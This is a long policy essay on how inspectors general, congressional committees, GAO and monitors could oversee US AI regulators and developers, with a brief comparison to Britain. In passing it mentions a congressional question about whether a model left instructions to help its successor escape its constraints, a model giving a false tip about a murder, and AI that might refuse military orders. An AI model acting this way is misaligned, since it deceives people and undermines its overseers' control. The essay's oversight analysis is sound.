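Staff at a government testing centre have a clearer place to take a concern than staff at an AI company. If a CAISI employee thought managers had hidden a worrying test result, they could go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who can read CAISI's files without the managers' permission and is supposed to protect the employee's identity. The inspector general would find it much harder to examine the developer whose model failed the test.

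### Audit and investigation in one office

In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, along with weaknesses in the units that should have caught it. Congress gave the department an inspector general in 1976, then created 12 more at other agencies, including the Department of Commerce, through the Inspector General Act of 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a Senate committee wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when officials control the audits of their own programmes. The federal government now has 70 inspectors general created by statute, and the 1978 Act governs 63 of them.

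The Act puts audit and investigation in one office. The Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general, for example, audited waiting times across a regional network of hospitals and investigated staff at one of those hospitals who had allegedly manipulated waiting times to meet targets. An inspector general could similarly audit whether CAISI follows its own testing procedures and investigate an official suspected of altering a result.

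The head of an agency generally cannot stop its inspector general's audits or investigations. Inspectors general hire their own staff, have direct access to the agency's records, can put witnesses under oath, and can subpoena documents from outside the government. Some offices can also make arrests and carry out search warrants. At the larger agencies, Congress funds the inspector general through a separate account. The president's budget must show how much the inspector general asked for, so Congress can see any cut.

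### The double reporting line

Inspectors general report to both Congress and the head of their agency. Twice a year, by 30 April and 31 October, they send the agency head a summary of their work, including recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The agency head has 30 days to pass it to Congress, and may add comments but not change the text. The public must be able to read it within 60 days.

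An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. Officials call this report a seven-day letter.

Suppose that on 1 April 2027 the Commerce Department's inspector general concludes that CAISI's managers hid evidence that a model could attack power grids. If the finding appeared only in the next half-yearly summary, Congress might not see it until 30 November, and the public until 30 December. A seven-day letter would get it to Congress by 8 April.

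Both routes go through the agency head, who may have the most to hide. In 2019, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies decided that a whistleblower's complaint about foreign interference in an election was urgent enough for Congress to see. Justice Department lawyers disagreed, and the acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) reports that CIGIE, the inspectors general's coordinating council, protested to the attorney general. The inspector general had told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it within weeks.

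Inspectors general can speak to Congress directly, because the Act requires them to keep it "fully and currently informed". An AI law could make this more dependable by having inspectors general send urgent reports to Congress and the agency head at the same time, much as the July FRONTIER Act would have IVOs report to the developer and the government together.

### What an inspector general cannot do

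An inspector general can only recommend changes. In the power-grid example, the inspector general could not make CAISI publish the result, discipline its managers or stop the model's release. The restriction exists because an official who ran part of a programme could not audit it impartially. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about recent efforts to have inspectors general help design anti-fraud systems that they may later have to criticise.

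Inspectors general usually cannot compel testimony from people outside the government. A CAISI employee who refuses to answer questions may face discipline, but a former employee who has taken a job with a developer can decline the interview. A few inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, have wider powers to summon witnesses.

Some agency heads can block an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds. The defense secretary can do this, although Congress must receive an explanation. The commerce secretary has no equivalent power under the Act. Before lawmakers move a testing programme from CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, to a Defense Department body such as the National Security Agency, they should therefore consider who could inspect it. Secret tests might be safer there, but an inspector general could find it harder to check them.

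### Why private developers are mostly out of reach

Each inspector general belongs to a particular agency. The Commerce Department's inspector general could ask whether CAISI tested every model it had agreed to test, or whether an official did a favour for one company. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the inspector general could also examine how the new Under Secretary licensed IVOs.

An inspector general can reach a private developer mainly when the developer takes federal money or deceives a federal agency. If the Commerce Department paid a developer to build testing software, the department's inspector general could check how the company spent the money. If the developer gave CAISI false records, the inspector general could investigate that as fraud on a federal programme. The inspector general could also subpoena the developer's correspondence with CAISI if it was needed to judge CAISI's conduct,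 even if nobody suspected the developer of anything.

The courts have limited how far inspectors general can go. In 1993, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a subpoena that the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general had served on the Burlington Northern railway. The inspector general wanted to audit whether the company was handling its railway retirement taxes correctly. The court held that such routine checks were the job of the agencies that ran the programme, and that the inspector general could not take them over.

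An inspector general therefore cannot act as a substitute regulator of AI developers. If a developer set 2,000 untested copies of a model to work on its research code, as in the earlier example, the Commerce Department's inspector general could ask why CAISI had not known, but could not audit the company just to find out whether the copies were safe. Congress could pass a law allowing such audits, but the office would then be regulating companies as well as checking their regulator, and someone else would have to audit its regulatory work.

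### Three ways to adapt the model

Lawmakers could rely on the ordinary inspector general of an AI regulator, create a special inspector general for one programme, or put an inspector inside the company.

| | Regulator's inspector general | Special inspector general | Private-sector inspector or monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The president with the Senate's consent, or the head of a smaller agency | The president, usually with the Senate's consent | A court or public authority, or the company with its approval |
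| Who pays | Congress | Congress | Usually the company |
| Who can dismiss | The president, or the agency's head or board | The president | The court or authority that oversees the appointment |
| Who receives reports | The agency head and Congress | Congress, every quarter, and often the agencies involved | The court or authority, and usually the company |
| Reach inside a developer | Contracts, grants, fraud and records relevant to the regulator's conduct | Similar, but across every agency in the programme | Whatever the order or agreement covers |

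An ordinary inspector general is the easiest kind to arrange, because the three main federal bills would all put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which already has one. Such inspectors are good at discovering that a regulator has been too lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general did so in the case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, but only after acid had eaten into the reactor lid. Commerce's inspector general would need staff who could repeat a model evaluation, because otherwise the office would have to accept the regulator's account of the result.

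If Congress created a separate AI agency, it would have to decide who appoints the inspector general. A former general counsel of GAO argued that inspectors are more independent when the person who appoints them is further from the agency under audit, which favours appointment by the president over appointment by the agency head. Others reply that presidential appointments make the job more political. At an agency run by a board, removing the inspector general takes a two-thirds vote, or four votes on a commission of five.

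A special inspector general follows a programme across agencies for a limited time. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction could examine all federal spending on rebuilding the country, while the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only the military's share. Congress also created special inspectors general for the bank rescue and for pandemic lending, but none was operating in August 2026. A special inspector general could suit AI work spread across the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories, or a government project to build human-level AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends specialised internal audit for such a project.

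Congress has tended to define a special inspector general's job by a sum of money and to close the office as the spending ends. That design would need to change for AI, because little money changes hands when a developer lets CAISI test a model, and the danger could grow after spending falls. The law would have to define the job by activity, such as testing models or storing their weights, and set a closing date that does not depend on spending. It should also say whether the special inspector general or the agency's own inspector general takes the lead, because otherwise each may leave difficult cases to the other.

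### Inspectors inside the company

Private-sector inspectors general grew out of efforts to remove organised crime from New York's construction industry in the late 1980s. A company hires an outside firm of lawyers, auditors and investigators to prevent and report wrongdoing, often because a public customer insists. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, New York City assigned four such firms to monitor contractors for fraud while they cleared the World Trade Center site. A government that bought AI services could similarly require the developer to host an inspector for the length of the contract.

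A monitor does similar work under a court order or a legal settlement, usually after misconduct. For example, if California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach ended in a settlement, it could give a monitor access to unreleased models. The monitor could then see far more of the company than any federal inspector general.

Apple's experience shows why the wording of the order appointing a monitor matters. In 2013, after finding that Apple had conspired to fix the price of e-books, a judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor the company for two years. Apple, which had to pay him, objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives, and tried to have the courts remove him. Apple lost, but an appeals court made clear in 2014 that Bromwich's job was to assess Apple's compliance policies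 and training, not to investigate whether employees were obeying the law. A monitor with the same limits at an AI developer could approve an excellent policy for restricting internal models while staff ignored it.

The public may also learn very little from a monitor's work. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor in a 2012 settlement over money laundering. A judge later ordered one of the monitor's reports released in redacted form, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2017. An AI settlement should therefore require a public summary from the start.

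Monitors who hope for work from other companies may hesitate to be strict, and settlements often let the company propose candidates. The federal government has also become more reluctant to use monitors. In May 2025, the Justice Department told its criminal prosecutors to weigh the cost of a monitor against the benefit and to cap fees. These rules do not bind state attorneys general or judges, so an AI developer may now be more likely to get a monitor through a state case than a federal one.

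### The dismissals of January 2025

The Inspector General Act does not specify which reasons for dismissing an inspector general are sufficient. It relies instead on 30 days' notice to Congress. According to an older Congressional Research Service note, this gives Congress time to talk the president out of the decision. In 2022, Congress added a requirement for "detailed and case-specific reasons". President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general under the new rules in 2024.

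On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed inspectors general at many agencies without the required notice. They received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, American Oversight says at least 17, and The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026) puts the number of agencies at 19.

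Eight of the inspectors general fired by President Trump sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, as Law & Crime reported, but refused to reinstate them because he could have sent Congress the proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing 30 days in the job "is not irreparable harm".

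Reyes postponed deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a separate case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court sided with the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the ruling as the end of a 90-year settlement that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial.

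The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how *Slaughter* affects inspectors general. At the least, Congress would take a legal risk by allowing the president to dismiss an AI inspector only for misconduct. Appointment by a board also protects an inspector less than it once did, because a president who can replace the board's members can choose people who will vote to remove the inspector. A more drastic option, discussed in Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch*, is to move the office to Congress. This would end the president's power over the office, but it would probably have to give up law-enforcement powers such as making arrests.

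The dismissals appear to have weakened the offices themselves. The Daily Record reports that they lost 16.6 percent of their staff between January 2025 and early 2026, a larger share than the government as a whole. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis in which some offices published far fewer reports than usual in the six months to March 2026. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026), a news article reposted by Rep. Huffman's office, describes one new inspector general, a former Republican congressman, who publicly praised the president and attacked one of his rivals. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, eleven current and former employees say that new inspectors general were promoting the officials they should be checking. These employees may be unhappy for other reasons, and publishing fewer reports does not prove that the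 remaining work is poor. But the accounts are consistent with one another, and a CAISI employee who read them might well hesitate to make a complaint.

Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the legal protections for inspectors general "super-thin" and argues that much of their independence came from custom, which Congress once enforced. If that is right, copying the 1978 Act into an AI law would reproduce their powers without the custom that protected their independence.

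### The fight over the coordinating council

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains the staff of inspector general offices, arranges for the offices to review one another's work and publishes their reports on oversight.gov. It also settles disputes over which inspector general has jurisdiction. That role could matter a good deal for AI programmes that several departments share.

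Most of the funding for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) comes from inspectors general's offices. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* asked for $22.5 million, of which Congress would provide only $1.85 million directly. But the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to release the money before the council can spend it, and in September 2025 OMB refused to do so. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*, an OMB spokesperson said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and had sometimes lied to the public. Oversight.gov and many inspectors general's websites went offline, along with some fraud-reporting pages.

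Members of both parties objected. The Republican senators Collins and Grassley demanded an explanation, and the House Democrats Garcia and Raskin (2025) put the withheld money at $28 million or more. OMB restored funding in November, after more than a month. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Trump Administration Restores Vital Whistleblower Resources After Pressure From Cantwell* puts the restored amount at $4.3 million, about 15 percent of the Democrats' figure. The complaint in a December lawsuit, published by the ethics group CREW (2025), accuses OMB of trying to close the council.

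The dispute then moved to Congress. In July 2026, the House Oversight Committee approved a bill to abolish CIGIE and give its responsibilities to OMB. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would end any function that the bill did not transfer. The full House had not scheduled a vote by 24 September, according to American Oversight.

The bill's supporters reasonably point to a GAO study that found the council often missed requirements when it investigated misconduct by inspectors general (Newhouse 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). But GAO recommended better procedures, which would fix the problem without putting the White House in charge of people who audit the administration. Fifteen former inspectors general oppose the bill in POGO's *Former IGs to Congress Protect CIGIE's Independence*, and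 a panel of the council's former leaders proposed its own reforms in September (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*).

An AI inspector's budget should not depend on a yearly release of money by officials the inspector may have to criticise. Congress could fund the office several years in advance or let developers' fees go straight to it, although OMB might still find ways to delay the money.

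Congress could also make it less useful to dismiss an inspector general in the middle of an inquiry. Under the current Act, a deputy the inspector general named in advance takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else, but only a person with recent experience in an inspector general's office and only after 30 days' notice. An AI law could also require the office to send its unfinished findings to the relevant committees of Congress on the day an inspector general leaves for any reason, with classified material going through secure channels.

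## Legislatures, their committees and their audit offices

A congressional committee could use an inspector general's unfinished findings to question a developer's chief executive in public, write a new law, or change the budget of an agency that had ignored a warning, none of which the inspector general could do. Its members also answer to voters, which gives them a better claim than any auditor to decide how much risk from AI the public should accept.

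Legislatures also oversee the other oversight bodies. In late 2026, House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling AI chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary decide whether to suspend a dangerous model, so a future committee might have to ask similar questions about a safety decision.

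Congress can strengthen or weaken a regulator through its budget, but only if the administration spends the money as instructed. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to chair the House Science Committee, wants spending laws that are "more prescriptive", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Such a law could require an AI regulator to hire a minimum number of evaluators by a set date.

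### Subpoenas and contempt

In practice, the power to compel evidence belongs to the majority party. In August 2026, House Democrats, who were in the minority, sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked for answers by 24 August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply, and the Democrats could not make its executives testify. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will gain that power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

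A congressional committee can issue a subpoena for documents or testimony without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. If a witness refuses, the full House or Senate can refer the case for criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in jail. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness but does not compel them to hand over the documents. The Senate can instead ask a federal court to order a private witness to comply. The House has no equivalent statute but has authorised lawsuits by resolution. Each chamber can also arrest a witness itself, though neither has done so since the 1930s.

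The Senate's power to enforce subpoenas in court is probably the most dependable route against an AI developer in 2027, because it does not need the administration's help. President Trump "has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP. But going to court is slow. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, about how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Its chief executive refused to comply. The Senate voted 96–0 to go to court, and in August 2016 a judge ordered him to hand over the documents. At the recent pace, a developer could release nearly three major models in those ten months.

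Companies may feel more pressure than government officials to cooperate with congressional investigators. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* predicts that if the administration resists demands for evidence, investigators may turn to companies and private citizens, who risk more by refusing.

### What Congress may ask a private company

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The courts treat them as part of Congress's power to make laws, so an inquiry needs a legislative purpose, meaning it must concern a subject on which Congress could legislate.

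The Supreme Court first enforced a limit of this kind in *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881). The House had jailed Hallet Kilbourn for 45 days for refusing to answer questions about a private real-estate partnership. The Court ruled that the House had no general power to inquire into citizens' private affairs. But in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Court upheld a Senate subpoena to a banker whose brother, a former attorney general, had allegedly failed to prosecute corruption. The Court reasoned that the banker's evidence could help Congress write laws about the Justice Department, even though the Senate had no particular bill in mind.

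In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a labour organiser who had refused to tell a House committee about former associates in the communist movement. It did so because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The Court also said that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure.

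A frontier developer would find it hard to use these cases to avoid questions about safety. Congress is considering several bills on testing and security, so a committee can easily explain why it needs to know how a company tests its internal models. Demands for personal records are harder to justify. In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, a committee considering whistleblower protection could reasonably demand the researchers' messages to METR, but probably not their medical records.

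Committee members can weaken their case by talking as if the hearing were a punishment. When a social media user suggested "televised trials" of technology executives on election night, Senator Ed Markey replied with a joke about how many subpoenas Democrats would print. Judges rarely stop a valid inquiry because of its members' motives, but a committee that writes down its legislative question before issuing a subpoena gives a reluctant company fewer grounds to object.

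A president has more protection from congressional subpoenas than a company does. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to look more closely when Congress seeks a president's personal papers. A committee investigating the president's investments in an AI company could face that stricter test even if it sent the subpoena to the president's bank.

Witnesses also keep their right not to incriminate themselves, and granting them immunity can cause a prosecution to fail, as it did in the Iran-Contra affair. Committees have long claimed they need not respect the confidentiality of a company's communications with its lawyers. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Mazars* suggests otherwise, so a developer would probably contest a demand for its lawyers' internal review of an incident.

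### Police patrols and fire alarms

Congress cannot watch every agency all the time. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of deciding where to look. In police-patrol oversight, legislators check a sample of an agency's work for problems on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains.

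McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from outsiders, to "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations themselves. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining actions that nobody objects to and can still miss serious violations. With fire alarms, other people do most of the monitoring, and legislators get credit for solving problems that voters care about.

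Legislators can use routine reports from AI regulators for "police patrol" oversight, in which they regularly look for problems themselves. In December 2025, for example, an oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology. Its chairman said the government should keep assessing whether existing safeguards and reporting systems were adequate (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025)). Whistleblower reports and notices of critical safety incidents are used for "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators respond to problems that others bring to their attention.

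The Hugging Face breach shows that a fire alarm can get legislators' attention quickly, though legislation still moves slowly. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that about a month after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and for a committee to take up the bill in September. But by mid-September, the bill's main sponsor hoped only for a hearing in November.

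Fire alarms work less well when the people at risk cannot see the danger. In the earlier example, nobody outside the company would know that 2,000 untested copies of a model were editing the company's research code. Employees might know, but they might think the practice is normal or be afraid to speak up. The first alarm could also be a catastrophic failure. Representative Sam Liccardo argues that Congress has already repeated the mistake it made with social media by waiting for documented harm before acting.

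A patrol has to be fairly thorough to make up for this. Suppose a regulator receives 60 confidential reports in a year, three of which describe a serious problem that the regulator has ignored. If committee staff read ten at random, they have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. If they read 30, the chance rises to 88 percent. Staff would do better to choose the reports by risk, starting with those in which a developer rejected an auditor's advice.

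### What Congress would receive under the FRONTIER Act

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would lead to many reports, but the most detailed would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| Report | How often | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The Under Secretary's summary of critical safety incidents, without names | Yearly, starting by 1 January 2028 | Congress and the president |
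| GAO's report on the verifier market | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee |
| A licensed verifier's (IVO's) assessment of a very large developer | At least every six months | The Under Secretary and the developer in full; the public in redacted form |
| A large developer's summary of risks from models it uses internally | Usually every three months | The Under Secretary, in confidence |

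A yearly summary is a poor way to alert Congress to incidents. If a developer reported a theft in February 2028, Congress might not hear about it from the Under Secretary until January 2029, and then without the company's name. The public versions of IVO assessments would be more useful, but a developer could redact anything that revealed its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might be what a committee wanted to examine.

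The bill exempts the assessments from public-records requests. The Commerce Department could not use that exemption to keep them from Congress, because the Freedom of Information Act does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee could ask for the full text and subpoena it if necessary. It would be simpler for the law to give the relevant committees secure access to every assessment as it arrives.

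Congress needs to know about emergency orders much sooner, since a provisional order against a model would last no more than 45 days. The secretary should have to send Congress each order on the day it takes effect, along with the written finding and any technical assessment behind it. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule them, so the committees should also learn whether the two disagreed.

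If Congress received only the orders, it would not hear about cases where an IVO warned of an imminent catastrophe and the secretary decided to do nothing. A report to Congress every six months should therefore list each warning the secretary received, the response and the reasons for it. Lau and colleagues' account of Trahan's November revision mentions no new reports to Congress.

### The Government Accountability Office

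The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does much of Congress's routine oversight. It has a strong legal right to federal agencies' records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them, with exceptions for some intelligence and law-enforcement material. Only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, before the end of a single 15-year term. GAO is therefore safer from presidential dismissals than the inspectors general are, although Congress could still cut its budget.

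GAO has little power over private companies. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law or an agreement, such as a federal contract, already entitles it to see them. GAO could examine how CAISI chose its tests and whether managers ignored the results. But if a developer gave CAISI access to a model voluntarily, GAO would have no automatic right to see the developer's own files.

Banking law offers a model for expanding GAO's access without making it a second regulator. GAO can audit the federal bank regulators and read their examination reports on individual banks, but it generally needs the regulator's written consent to examine an open bank on site, and it must keep much of what it learns confidential. An AI law could similarly let GAO read the Under Secretary's files and IVO assessments, and visit a developer with the regulator's consent.

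GAO's yearly report on the verifier market under the FRONTIER Act would cover barriers to entry and recommend ways to make IVOs more independent. The bill's section on these reports gives GAO no new right to inspect an IVO or developer. GAO could see what IVOs told the Under Secretary about their funding, but only the IVOs and developers may have the contracts and emails that show how a developer treats its IVO. Adding a sentence to the bill that gives GAO access to those records would close this gap.

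The first report might also come too early to show much. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for clients on 1 December that year. GAO's report would be due by 1 March 2028, but very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an IVO. GAO could describe who had applied for a licence but might have no finished assessments to examine, so the second report would matter more.

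### Eight committees for one draft

Congress divides its work among committees by subject, and AI touches most of those subjects. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools, jobs and rules for the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split most of the draft into 11 smaller bills. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor.

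The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to two committees. Energy and Commerce leads, and Science considers the parts within its jurisdiction (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Splitting the draft let the less disputed parts move first and meant that nobody had to consider the whole package at once.

Divided jurisdiction also causes trouble in investigations. On 1 and 2 December 2026, House investigators privately interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel about how the company's chips had reached China. Republicans excluded the House Intelligence Committee from the interviews, and several Democratic sources said their party had no part in that decision (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang*). Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said its regular intelligence briefings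 made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how companies might have evaded export controls. Investigators without those briefings might not recognise an incomplete answer.

### The dispute over a special committee

One remedy would be a special AI committee. Obernolte was pushing for one in the House in February 2025, and told Axios (2025) that existing committees feared losing jurisdiction. On 19 November 2026, after the elections, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates for Senate majority leader, asking them to consider a select committee on AI that would complement the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

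One of those candidates, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. His plan would also have strengthened oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The joint committee would not have taken over the existing committees' legislative work (IBTimes UK, *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*). The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favours a joint committee, to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

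Other lawmakers were less enthusiastic about a select committee on AI. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see details. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not given his view. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it.

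Cruz's objection is strongest against a committee with exclusive control of AI law, since banking and health committees know their own fields better. A joint committee that mainly investigated would be easier to defend. It could employ technical staff, receive incident reports and take the lead when several committees wanted the same witness. It would need its own subpoena power, or it would have to ask the committees it coordinated to issue subpoenas for it.

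Legislators already have less formal groups, which can share knowledge but cannot compel evidence. House Democrats set up a party commission on AI in December 2025 to work with the existing committees (Rep. Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). A new cross-party caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause.

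### What the incoming chairs have promised

Democrats have promised many investigations, but few of their specific promises concern how developers test or control their models. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements, and those from late November mostly concern Nvidia, chip exports and government surveillance.

| Committee | Leading Democrat | Stated interest |
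|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | Corruption, and companies that benefited from ties to the president |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren | Cuts to science agencies, with AI as a priority for legislation |
| House Intelligence | Jim Himes | How advanced Nvidia chips reached China |
| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks | A public hearing with Huang |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Nvidia's compliance with export controls |

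Congress will probably pay attention to AI developers. Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'* quotes a Punchbowl News forecast that Democrats will want to question OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei about their products. Lau and colleagues also list companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to pursue. At a good first hearing, members could ask why Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip about a murder, and what other developers would have noticed.

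### Partisanship, expertise and secrecy

Garcia's message on election night was "Lawyer up". A chair who promises to expose wrongdoing before seeing the evidence gives the other party a reason to dismiss the findings. A developer could then wait for the next election instead of changing its conduct. Investigators who want their findings to last should share documents with both parties and agree on the basic facts before they argue about blame.

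Committees also lack technical staff. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and GAO now has a technology team, but that team serves all of Congress. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable with AI executives, members asked about pornographic images, AI that might refuse military orders, and energy use, according to Rep. Min's office. These are legitimate concerns, but they leave little time for any one technical question. House members usually get five minutes each at a hearing, so a practised executive can often avoid a difficult follow-up. Committees can let trained staff question a witness for longer, and should do so when understanding an incident depends on logs and test results.

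Some evidence has to stay secret, but secrecy can also hide poor work. In 2023, Senator Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and others. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize the Senate for releasing no comprehensive record, and think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills. Its effect on those bills is hard to test, because many bills also fail after public hearings. But the missing record is a serious fault in itself, because outsiders could not check what the executives had claimed.

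A transcribed private interview is a reasonable compromise for sensitive subjects. Investigators can ask a developer's executive about a security weakness without revealing it to attackers, then publish a redacted transcript and question the executive in public about the rest. Developers may still hesitate to hand over secrets, because they cannot sue members of Congress for revealing them in a floor speech. A committee could reassure developers by reading the most dangerous material in a secure room and keeping no copy.

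None of these weaknesses is a reason to leave the main political choices to someone else, because voters can remove legislators who choose badly.

### How Britain does it

British committees have fewer ways to force a witness to appear, but more protection from party leaders. Select committees of the House of Commons examine the work of government departments. Members of Parliament elect most of the chairs by secret ballot, and the parties share the posts roughly in proportion to their seats. The committees can summon witnesses, but the Commons has not fined anyone for contempt since 1666. In 2019, it reprimanded the political strategist Dominic Cummings for contempt after he refused to give evidence about false news, but he still did not appear.

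The National Audit Office does for Parliament roughly what GAO does for Congress. It can audit the government department that runs the UK AI Security Institute, but it has no general right to audit AI developers and may not question the merits of government policy. It could examine whether the institute spent its money well, but not whether Britain should license frontier models.

The UK's National Audit Office reports to the Public Accounts Committee, which always has a chair from the opposition. In the US Congress, the majority controls subpoenas and the hearing schedule, so an inquiry that would embarrass the president is least likely when the president's party is in charge. A special AI committee in Congress could copy part of the British arrangement by letting its minority members call a set number of witnesses each year and subpoena them if necessary.

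## How oversight changes between companies, contractors and government projects

A legislative committee can summon witnesses from a private company, a defence contractor or a government laboratory, but most other overseers have far more power over some of these organisations than others. Suppose a new AI model can break into well-defended computer networks. A company might build it with its own money or under a Defense Department contract, or a government laboratory might build it. The danger would be the same in each case, but different people could examine the model, stop it or tell the public about it.

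| | Private company | Company under government contract | Government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Hired auditors and invited officials; other officials usually need a warrant | The same people, plus government auditors whom the contract admits | Inspectors general, GAO and some legislators, with the right clearances |
| What insiders may withhold | Legal advice from most overseers, and trade secrets from the public | Also classified work, and records unrelated to the contract | Classified work, and confidential advice to leaders |
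| Who pays for oversight | The company pays its auditors, and taxpayers pay most regulators | Mostly taxpayers, because contract prices often cover the cost of compliance | Taxpayers |
| Who can order a stop | Managers or a court | Also the contracting officer, for work under the contract | The project's head, the president, or Congress by cutting off money |
| What the public may learn | What the company chooses to publish or the law requires | The contract's value and some audit findings | Unclassified reports |

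Officials have stronger rights of access to a government project than to a private company, but they can tell the public less about what they find.

### Inspecting a private company

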